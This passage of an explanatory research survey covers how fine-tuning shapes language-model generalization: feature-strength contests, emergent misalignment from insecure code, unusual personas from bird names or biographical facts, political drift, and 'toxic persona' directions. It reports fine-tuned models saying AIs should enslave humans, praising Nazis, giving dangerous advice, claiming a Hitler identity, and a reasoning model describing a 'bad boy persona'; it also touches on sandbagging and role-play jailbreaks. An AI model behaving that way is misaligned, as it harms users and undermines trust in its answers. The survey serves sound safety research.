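Suppose the model gives 99% probability to the answer that fits language on Spanish prose, and 95% on English code. The log-odds are ln(99/1) = 4.6 and ln(95/5) = 2.9, which average to a margin of about 3.8 nats for language. A margin of zero means no overall preference, and every 2.3 nats multiplies the odds by ten.

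### One number per feature

The researchers found that they could give each feature a single strength s such that

margin(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of their game. If language beat code by 6 nats and code beat lying by 5, language should beat lying by about 11. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the predictions.

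To test the scale, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the rest and predicted the winner of the missing pair. They were right in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. In fine-tuning, when feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time.

Simple differences between the texts do not explain this success. Passage length correctly predicted the winner 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout each did so 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Word counts were right about 67% of the time, but features such as language affect which words occur.

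The scale predicts the outcomes of new pairings only between features that have already competed. For a feature outside the 37, researchers would first have to run some contests with it or find another property that predicts its strength.

### Which features were strong

Features that affect a whole text, such as its language or the use of leetspeak (replacing letters with digits, as in "h3ll0"), were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This pattern fits RoBERTa's strong preference for title case, which also changes words throughout a sentence. It is harder to compare with GPT-3's preference for sentiment, because the surface features in that study were mostly small, such as a final exclamation mark.

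The weak features include several that developers most want to detect. If a developer trains a classifier to catch sycophancy, but every sycophantic example has a user who is visibly seeking approval, the classifier may learn to recognize that kind of user and miss sycophancy toward everyone else. Similarly, if a developer has no natural examples of a model deliberately underperforming and has to produce them artificially, a classifier trained on them might learn to recognize signs of the artificial process instead.

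### Why probes and fine-tuning differ

The researchers trained one kind of probe on the original model's activations averaged over all the tokens in a passage, and another on its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They also measured how far each feature shifts the activations when nothing else changes on average.

For the averaging probe, this shift largely determined a feature's strength. A feature's influence grew roughly with the square of the shift, as in the linear model in the theory section. Whole-text features therefore do well, since they change the activations at many tokens, while a single planted word has little effect on the average.

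Feature strengths in fine-tuned models ranked differently from those of the averaging probe, with a rank correlation of only 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of the disagreement came from planted marks and safety-related features. Fine-tuned models responded to many of the planted marks more strongly than the shift in activations would suggest. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect that fine-tuning can teach the model's attention layers to pick out a single word that averaging would dilute.

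The shift at the last token predicted the results of fine-tuning better, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Probe results therefore depend on where researchers place the probe, and an averaging probe may mispredict what fine-tuning will do. Lovering and colleagues' measure avoids part of this problem. They trained all of the model's weights to detect a feature, so they measured how quickly fine-tuning could learn it.

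A feature's strength for probes also varied by layer. Language was fairly strong in the early layers, weaker in the middle and strongest near the end. The presence of an argument for a thesis showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the top in the middle layers. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI ranked near the bottom in every layer, so choosing a different layer would not have fixed a detector for them.

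### Naming the feature, making it stronger and using a larger model

A developer who wants the model to learn the weaker feature can try naming it in the training prompts. The researchers added instructions to, for example, classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. This usually moved fine-tuned models toward the named feature, including in most cases where they had previously favored the competing one. The method resembles inoculation prompting, which names an unwanted behavior during training to make it less common later.

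Naming a feature in the instruction had little effect on the averaging probe, even though the instruction came before the passage and could influence how the model processed it. The instruction seems to have changed the answer without changing much about how the model represented the passage. Some of the strongest features did worse when the researchers named them in fine-tuning, perhaps because they had little room to improve.

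Another approach is to make the weaker feature more obvious. For lying, the researchers used passages in which every sentence was a dramatic falsehood, such as one claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. When lying competed with emotional tone, the fine-tuned model still classified this passage by its flat tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats.

Across 380 pairs, making the losing feature more intense moved fine-tuned models toward it by 3.7 nats on average, which multiplies the odds by about 40. This changed the winner in 58% of near-ties but was not enough in clear contests, where margins were usually 10 to 30 nats. The probe moved by only 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in one of 663 contests.

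The ranking changed somewhat when the researchers repeated the contests involving safety-related features with Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many weights. All of these features became stronger in fine-tuning, harmful advice the most, but most stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Naming the intended feature also worked well at this size, even for lying. It is unclear whether the trend continues in the much larger models that companies deploy.

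The overall ranking was largely the same in other models. On 100 pairs, the researchers compared Qwen3-1.7B with two larger Qwen3 models, a Llama model and an OLMo model, and found correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be specific to one company's pretraining data, although all of these models learned from large amounts of similar text.

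### Counterexamples and a third group of texts

The researchers also added counterexamples from both missing groups, labeled according to the weaker feature. In the contest between language and code, these would be English code labeled X and Spanish prose labeled Y. The counterexamples' effect depended on how many there were, not on their share of the training set.

The description-length theory predicts roughly this, since the number of counterexamples affects the bits needed to encode the labels much more than their dilution does. A model that keeps using the stronger feature needs about 469 bits if 100 of 1,000 examples contradict that feature, and 808 bits if 100 of 10,000 do. Keeping the share at 10% in the larger dataset would mean 1,000 counterexamples and 4,690 bits.

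This also affects how to read the percentages in earlier studies. A share of 0.1% was ten sentences for Warstadt and colleagues but two for Lovering and colleagues, whose training sets were smaller. A developer with a million examples may therefore not need tens of thousands of counterexamples, though the number needed depends on the two features.

Sometimes a developer can collect only one of the missing groups. The researchers tested this case by adding one complete group to the original two and leaving out the fourth. For example, they might add English code labeled X and test the model on Spanish prose. Two rules fit these three groups. One is to answer X for code, and the other is to answer X for anything that is code or Spanish.

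The third group moved nearly every pair by 10 to 20 nats toward the intended feature. The model then classified the fourth group correctly in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the competing feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviors. Adding a third group had almost no effect when the competing feature was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak.

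Dasgupta and colleagues' movie-review network also gained little from adding a single combination of features to the training data. A developer who adds only one missing combination should therefore test the model on the other.

### Preference training and reward models

In most of these contests, the model chose between two labels, but developers usually fine-tune language models to write text. To test whether the ranking still applied, the researchers trained the model to behave differently on the two groups of prompts, such as being cheerful on one and gloomy on the other. On conflict prompts, the model's behavior followed the same feature that had won in the classifier for every clearly decided pair they tried, and about 90% of its responses in those pairs fitted that feature.

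Direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, gave almost the same figure. The shares were about 92% when the trained behavior was refusing, 80% when it was advising caution and 78% when it was disclosing something. These tests used clearly separated features, so they don't show what happens in close contests.

The ranking also held for reward models. The researchers trained them on comparisons in which the better response also had a particular style, and the models learned to favor the styles that had won the labeling contests. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model could reward the style as well as the quality the model was meant to measure. The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's playful personality may have started in a similar way, though nobody has tested that case on the feature-strength scale.

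The ranking was less clear when the model learned from examples in its prompt. Across 32 pairs, the correlation with fine-tuning was about 0.63, but the margins were around six times smaller. Qwen3-1.7B could hardly do the classification task without fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence about how larger models use examples.

### Ties, reversals and the study's reliability

The strength scale works best when one feature is much stronger than the other. When the two were nearly equal, in about 40% of fine-tuning runs the model used neither feature and gave almost every passage the same answer. Repeating the training on the same data could also change which feature won, so a developer can't assume from one run of a close contest that the next will go the same way.

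Reversing the correlation between two features also sometimes changed which one the model learned. When the researchers trained the model to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones, it learned to use mood. When they instead paired confidence with sadness and hesitation with happiness, it learned to use confidence. Assigning each feature a single strength cannot explain this, because the same feature would then be stronger in both cases. Whether the model learned sycophancy or hesitant wording also depended on the direction of the correlation. Such reversals occurred almost only in fine-tuning and were more common when the model represented the two features in related ways, but the researchers found no rule that predicted them.

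People chose the experiments and wrote the report, but AI agents did most of the work in this study, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, and gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The main worry was the automatically written passages, which people had only spot-checked. For instance, if Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote unconvincing examples of sycophancy, sycophancy could look weaker than it is. The low ranking of lying seems less vulnerable to this, because lying lost clear contests even when every sentence was plainly false.

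The earlier studies also support the central result. They used different models and texts, and found that a model's preference between two features that match its training data is often predictable. None of them tested many features at once. When the August 2026 study went from two matching features to six, the probes and fine-tuned models agreed less, and how much they agreed depended on the layer. Feature strengths measured in pairs may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning data, where many features can match at once.

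## Narrow fine-tuning that changes unrelated behavior

In the experiments with competing text features, researchers chose in advance which two features would match the labels. When a developer fine-tunes a model to write answers, the examples also match many latent features, which are present but not named or labeled. These can include the writer's intentions, historical period and politics. A model that learns one of them may show it on subjects absent from the training data. It then has a new persona, meaning a pattern of behavior that appears across many topics and can be described in a few words.

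### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on simple requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They discovered by accident that this training had affected more than the model's code. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

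On neutral questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice without a warning, or expressed admiration for Nazis, though it also gave many normal answers. In a 2025 talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers considerably more often. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect with GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on a general benchmark and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rates depend on the model, the dataset and the judge. Some open models hardly show the effect.

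Training data other than code can also have this effect. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, and the model then gave a misaligned answer to someone who needed money quickly.

Betley, Tan and colleagues used several controls to find which property of the data caused the misalignment. A model trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. In another control's training data, the user asked for insecure code for a harmless reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The responses contained the same kind of flawed code, but the model trained on them gave almost no misaligned answers to the neutral questions.

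The models in this teaching control still learned the task. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they write insecure code about as often as models trained without the teaching request. The apparent intent behind the code differed. However, the control did not entirely eliminate misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports misaligned answers when the test prompts resembled the teaching requests.

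Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, and that weakening might have produced the same answers. The researchers therefore compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, so a loss of refusals alone does not explain why it began to produce harmful content when nobody asked for any.

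Another dataset consisted only of number sequences. To create it, the researchers instructed a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. Its outputs included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then removed the instruction and fine-tuned another model on the sequences. This model also gave misaligned answers, at least when the questions had a format similar to the training prompts. Continuing a list of numbers harms nobody, so the model must have picked up the misalignment from signs of the character that produced the numbers.

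Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when a question had the same layout as the coding prompts, even if the question was about humans and AI. The misalignment therefore spread far beyond programming but was still strongest when prompts resembled the training data.

### Old bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes

Emergent misalignment could reflect something specific to harmful data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless but unusual examples. In one dataset, every prompt asked for a species of bird, and every answer gave a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. The dataset had only 208 examples, and the model saw each one three times.

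The fine-tuned model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the US has 38 states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. These questions are conflict tests because a rule that covers only bird names predicts modern answers, while a rule about the speaker's period predicts outdated ones.

A second dataset used the German names of cities that once belonged to Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. After training on it, the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. This generalization is less obvious than the one from the bird dataset, because a German speaker today might also use some of these names.

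In the third experiment, the model learned to name an Israeli dish whenever someone asked for a dish. It then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers used a tool that separates a model's activations into individual features, and compared the features before and after training. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not. The model had learned the examples through their connection to Israel, although the task was about food.

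Betley, Cocola and colleagues reproduced some of these results in open models, so they are not specific to GPT-4.1, but they do not occur in every training run. The researchers say that the 19th-century persona could be a collection of behaviors that share only the period, rather than one coherent character. In this study and the one on insecure code, they also made a persona appear only when a prompt contained a particular cue.

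### Economics answers and distant political opinions

Unlike old bird names, answers with a political slant are not rare in ordinary training data. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions, each with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and the researchers checked that they covered only economics. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version and asked the resulting models about topics such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste.

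A language model scored the political lean of every answer. The shift on a topic is

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before,

with positive values to the left. The researchers also built smaller datasets that a company might plausibly use, on business questions and workplace policy.

| Training answers | Examples | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
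| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |

The shifts were largest on ideological topics, but they also reached everyday subjects such as vacation planning and food. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly moved. Training on the balanced economics answers also shifted the model to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so some of the rightward shift may come from training on economics at all. The difference of 0.36 between the two slanted versions is therefore better evidence that the slant had an effect. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, where the shifts were −0.04 and +0.09.

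When Graham and colleagues asked for opinions on various groups of people, without leading the model toward any view, 28% of the right-leaning economics model's answers contained extreme content, compared with none of the original model's. Two other sets of 85 questions tested for hard-right and hard-left views, mostly with leading prompts, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. The right-leaning model scored 0.28 on the hard-right set and 0.31 on the hard-left set, while the original scored 0.09 and 0.11. Since both scores rose, training on right-leaning answers had made the model more likely to express extreme views in general, as well as more conservative.

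The persona also depended on details of the writing. The same economics content had a weaker effect when written in ChatGPT's conversational tone. Another model, trained on answers to 150 questions about music in the voice of a snobbish lover of classical music, moved right on some topics but left on the environment. This is roughly what one might expect if the model had learned to imitate a certain kind of professor, but it would be surprising if training had only moved it along a left-right scale.

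The tone of training data can change unrelated behavior even when the facts stay the same. A model trained on 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the style of a wellness magazine, pushed back less against dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.74 for the original model. It also became more credulous on the control questions, so this effect was less specific than the political one.

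### Sports teams

A favorite sports team is a weaker clue to political views than Graham and colleagues' economics answers, which state political positions, even if mildly. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the question "What's your favorite sports team?" The answers were 99 teams from the American South for one copy and 98 teams from coastal states for the other. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

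Each model then rated its support for nine political positions from 0 to 9. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The fine-tuned models' answers were more spread out, and some moved far from the original's. Both fine-tuned models often gave 0 for support of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, while the original gave 5.

But the two models' political answers shifted in much the same way, and in no clear partisan direction. Both models became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning on sports teams can change a model's political answers, but not that the model infers a fan's politics from the team.

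Terry suggests two other causes. The training may have taught the model to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having, or it may have made the models less coherent. When he asked them to explain unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted the rating or wrote nonsense. In one case, a model rated its support for gay marriage at 1, then wrote that the answer should have been 9.

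The data may also not have described a recognizable person, because every example named a different favorite team and no single fan has 99 favorites. Even knowing a fan's region for certain would reveal little about their politics. If 60% of Southern fans were conservative, learning that a speaker was a Southern fan would raise the probability that they were conservative to only 60%.

### Inference about the speaker

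During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of writers, and inferring who is writing helps it predict the text. Fine-tuning examples may serve as evidence about the writer in the same way. Betley, Cocola and colleagues express this idea with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the data under that hypothesis.

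These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an ordinary modern assistant gives an old bird name in one answer out of a thousand, while a 19th-century speaker and a modern assistant with a habit of using old bird names each do so in half of their answers. The table shows the result after three old names in a row.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three old names | Prior × likelihood | Probability afterwards |
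|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modern assistant | about 1 | 0.000000001 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8% |
| 19th-century speaker | 1 in a million | 0.125 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 98.2% |
| Modern assistant, old names for birds only | 1 in 100 million | 0.125 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0% |

Each example is 500 times more probable under the 19th-century hypothesis than under the ordinary one, so three examples are enough to overcome a prior of one in a million. As with the rules in the two-by-two table, such examples can't distinguish the 19th-century speaker from the assistant with the special habit, however many there are, so the odds between those two stay at 100 to 1.

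Whether the model learns a broad or a narrow persona therefore depends entirely on the prior. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the prior would favor the broad one because GPT-4.1's pretraining data contain many texts by or about people from the 19th century, but probably no examples of someone who speaks like a person from that time only when asked to name a bird.

The same reasoning fits the control experiments for insecure code. A helpful assistant would almost never hide a security flaw in a beginner's program, while a malicious one might do it often, so the examples are evidence that the speaker is malicious. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, a helpful assistant would provide it too, so the examples are little evidence of malice.

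Bayes' rule also predicts that a few ordinary examples from other subjects should make a large difference. Suppose the 19th-century speaker would give the modern answer to a question about technology 1% of the time, and the assistant with the special habit would give it 99% of the time. If the odds start at 100 to 1 in favor of the broad hypothesis, one modern answer in the training data makes them about even. A second makes the narrow hypothesis about 98 times as likely as the broad one.

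### The cost of a condition

Another explanation is that a broad trait requires fewer changes to the network than a narrow one. A model can fit the insecure-code data by being malicious only when it writes code, but it then has to detect when it is writing code and make the trait depend on that. A trait that applies everywhere requires neither step. This difference would explain why training produces the broad trait rather than the narrow one, whereas the lack of examples from other domains explains only why it can.

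The small linear model from the theory section shows how this could happen. Let feature A be 1 on every request and feature B be 1 only on requests in the trained domain, and let the score w_A·A + w_B·B measure how strongly the trait appears. Both features and the target are 1 on every training example, so gradient descent from zero gives each feature a weight of 0.5. On a request outside the domain, only A is active, so the score is 0.5 and the trait appears at half strength.

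Confining the trait to the domain would require w_A = 0 and w_B = 1. This fits the data equally well, but the sum of squared weights is 1, compared with 0.5 when both weights are 0.5. Spreading the trait over both features is therefore the smaller change. This resembles the result of fine-tuning on insecure code, where misaligned answers appeared everywhere but were more frequent on prompts that looked like the training data.

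There is some direct evidence that narrow traits require larger changes in real models. According to Betley, Cocola and colleagues, Turner and colleagues compared narrow and broad forms of misalignment after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. The narrow form needed larger weights to perform equally well on the training data. Nobody has reported this measurement for the bird names. There is also indirect evidence from Zhang and colleagues, who tried 29 learning schedules and found no better-behaved alternative with any of them.

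The broad form may also fit the training data slightly better. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work in which the broad form had a lower training error and was more stable than the narrow form. One possible reason is that the narrow form depends on a condition that the model can fail to recognize. Suppose a narrowly misaligned model fails to recognize one medical question in a hundred, and each failure makes the training answer 500 times less probable. Two failures in 200 examples would then make the whole dataset 250,000 times less probable. This probably doesn't explain the result of the bird experiment, where every prompt was a request to name a bird species and the condition was easy to recognize.

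If some training examples show normal behavior outside the domain, the linear model can no longer spread the trait beyond it. An example with A = 1, B = 0 and a target of 0 forces w_A to 0 and w_B to 1. Dubiński and colleagues saw something similar when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. With a system prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 25%. Speaker inference also predicts this, so the result fits both explanations without favoring either.

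### Observations that separate the explanations

The two accounts can both be true. Betley, Cocola and colleagues note that a penalty for complexity acts like a prior in Bayes' rule, and pretraining can influence both how probable a speaker seems and how simply a network can represent one. But the accounts lead to different predictions about which changes to an experiment should matter. The result should depend on who appears to be talking if the model infers a speaker, and on how hard the training domain is to detect if the condition adds too much complexity.

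The teaching control favors speaker inference. The flawed code is similar in both datasets, so ease of learning alone doesn't explain why a model would become malicious after training on one and not the other. It can explain why a trait spreads once a model has started to learn it, but not which trait the model learns.

An experiment with base models, which have had only pretraining, supports the same conclusion. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned them on conversations that labeled the two sides either "User" and "Assistant" or "User_1" and "User_2". After training on insecure code, 58.2% of answers were misaligned under the "Assistant" label, compared with 5.6% under "User_2". After training on secure code, the figures were 2.6% and 1.6%. Learning to limit the behavior to coding should be about equally hard under either label. But the labels suggest different speakers. An assistant that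 delivers insecure code is betraying its role, while an anonymous user may just be a poor programmer.

Prompting is another test, because examples in a prompt provide evidence about the speaker without changing any weights. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with several of the datasets from the study of bird names. One consisted of harmless biographical facts that match Hitler, such as his taste in music. Together, these facts produce his persona when a model is fine-tuned on them. With about six of them in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers to questions about its name and family. With about ten, its average alignment score on unrelated questions fell from 92 to 53 out of 100.

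Putting the bird names, German cities or Israeli dishes in the prompt produced essentially no such change, even with 90 examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues could not reproduce emergent misalignment by prompting either. Graham and colleagues put five economics examples in the prompt and reproduced most of the shift on other economics questions, but little of the right-leaning model's shift on distant topics.

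These failures count against the simplest version of speaker inference, in which the model recognizes a 19th-century speaker from the bird names and plays that role. Something about updating the weights seems to matter, as the cost explanation would suggest. Berczi and colleagues suggest instead that prompting works only for a persona that pretraining data represent clearly, such as a famous person. The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is also uneven, because fine-tuning used 208 bird names three times each.

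They describe both methods with one formula:

log-odds of a persona = prior + evidence from fine-tuning + evidence from the prompt.

If this is right, normal answers in a prompt should be able to cancel a fine-tuned persona, but less effectively as training continues. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then put examples of normal assistant answers in its prompt. The examples restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. This pattern fits the formula, but almost any theory in which longer training makes a change harder to reverse would also predict it.

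A stranger result from Graham and colleagues fits neither account well. They asked the politically trained models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The right-leaning models preferred right, clockwise and starboard, while the left-leaning models preferred left and counterclockwise. A conservative economist would have no reason to prefer clockwise, so the training probably strengthened an association between meanings of the word "right", which is a simpler process than inferring a speaker. The models showed no preference between east and west, so the association may be shallow.

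The 19th-century persona may spread beyond bird names because a general change is easier to learn than one limited to bird names. An easy test would be to add the same meaningless phrase to every training prompt. The model could then use the phrase as a simple condition for the persona, which should spread less to prompts without it. If the persona spreads because the model infers the speaker's period from the bird names, there is less reason to expect this change, since the phrase contains no information about the period. Evidence on such conditions is mixed, since the behaviors that Zhao and colleagues trained under particular system prompts only sometimes stayed confined to them.

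Researchers proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and Betley, Cocola and colleagues say that explaining a result is different from predicting how a model will generalize from a new dataset. Someone who already knows which persona appeared can too easily choose a prior that favors it. Of the studies described here, only Terry's set out to test a specific political inference about the speaker, and the models did not behave as he expected. His data were a weak test, for the reasons above, but the failure shows that a plausible story about the speaker does not reliably predict how a model will generalize.

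A larger collection of cases could allow better tests. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets, found by automated search, that each produce one of eight behaviors in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. The behaviors include a 19th-century persona, and many of the datasets read like ordinary training data. One contains everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. To test whether a model infers a speaker from the text, researchers would have to identify the implied speaker before training. To test whether the size of the required change explains the behavior, they would have to measure in advance how large a change the narrow and broad behaviors each require.

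## How far a trained trait spreads, and whether it can be predicted

A developer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions can easily test it on more medical questions, but not on every other subject users might raise. It would help to know in advance how much of a trait will spread beyond the training domain. Researchers have tried to predict this from models' behavior, their activations and the training data.

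### A line that relates two rates

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They then measured how often each model showed the trained trait in the trained domain and in others, such as cooking or do-it-yourself repairs. Varying settings such as the learning rate produced models that had learned the trait to very different degrees.

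The two rates fall close to a straight line after a probit transform, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 (one standard deviation above the middle) and 97.7% becomes 2. If p_in is the rate inside the trained domain and p_out the rate in another domain, then

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, α sets the height of the line and β is its slope. Suppose, for illustration, that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe advice on 84.1% of medical questions has a transformed rate of 1, so the formula gives −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 for repairs, which corresponds to a rate of 54%.

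For 14 pairs of domains, a single line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across all five models. To test whether these lines could predict new results, the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its rates from the other four. The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points, and in 7 of 50 tests with unsafe advice, they were worse than guessing the missing model's average. OLMo-3-7B, for example, had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. To make such predictions, a developer would also need results from earlier training runs for the same two domains, because each pair has its own line.

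A simple model would produce such lines. Suppose fine-tuning raises one quantity, the strength of the trait, and each prompt has a threshold above which the trait appears. If the thresholds in each domain follow a bell curve, the transformed rates lie on a straight line whose slope is the spread of thresholds in the trained domain divided by the spread in the other domain. This model would fit the idea of a single persona, but the researchers did not test it.

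### Training settings and layers

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved models along the line without changing its slope. For Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes at different levels of weight decay differed by at most 0.13. These settings therefore reduce a trait's spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait in the trained domain.

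Updating only three consecutive layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. From medicine to repairs, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated the last three. The slope was lower for the last three layers in all ten pairs of domains. The table shows what these slopes would mean if both lines had the same height, with an invented value of α = −0.5.

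| Unsafe advice in the trained domain | Elsewhere, first layers updated | Elsewhere, last layers updated |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 13% | 19% |
| 50.0% | 31% | 31% |
| 84.1% | 55% | 45% |
| 97.7% | 78% | 59% |

A flatter line therefore limits the spread only when the model has learned the trait well. The measured rates show a similar pattern. In comparisons of runs with nearly equal rates in the trained domain, updating the last layers lowered the rate elsewhere by a median of only 2 percentage points, but the median reduction was 28 points among runs where that trained-domain rate was at least 50%.

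Restricting training to late layers can also limit useful generalization. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. A given improvement on Wikipedia carried over less when they trained only late layers.

Sycophancy did not follow this pattern. Models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers updated. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily. The prompt format may also matter. In their examples of legal and medical training data, the user gives a name and then states a false belief. If prompts in the other domains look similar, a model could respond to the stated belief in much the same way whatever the subject.

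### Persona features

A trait that spreads across many topics may correspond to something inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for it in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, so that people can examine each direction separately. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million directions from pretraining text.

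They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice and selected the 1,000 directions whose activity had increased most on a set of test prompts. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each direction by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving the answers coherent.

The researchers called the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that have the model play a character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other directions were related to sarcasm.

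Wang and colleagues offer an explanation close to speaker inference, in which fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens characters from pretraining who would give such answers, along with their other behaviors. A reinforcement learning experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, it also became broadly misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". The model received only scores for its own answers, so it could not have copied hidden traits from text written by another misaligned model.

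Monitoring these directions could reveal a change before ordinary tests do. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were wrong, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. But the researchers already knew which direction to watch, and finding one for an unknown problem would be harder.

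Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single direction produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. To check whether disturbing a model was enough to cause this, they also steered three of the models with directions chosen at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for directions chosen by meaning.

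But the size of a direction's shift during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment steering with it caused. Some directions that caused misalignment in an aligned model also failed to remove it from a fine-tuned one. Steering shows that a direction can produce misalignment, but this is weaker evidence that fine-tuning produces it in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues' results add to this doubt, because steering produced the most unsafe advice in the middle layers, and the slope between domains did not fall steadily with depth, whereas in fine-tuning it did.

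### Which texts produce the persona

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful directions, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. So either the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing must matter.

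An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the format matters more. They fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones had a larger effect. Human writing can therefore cause misalignment when it takes the form of answers. Since even the most upvoted answers had some effect, part of the effect may come from weakening the models' earlier safety training rather than strengthening a harmful character.

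### Traces of the training domain

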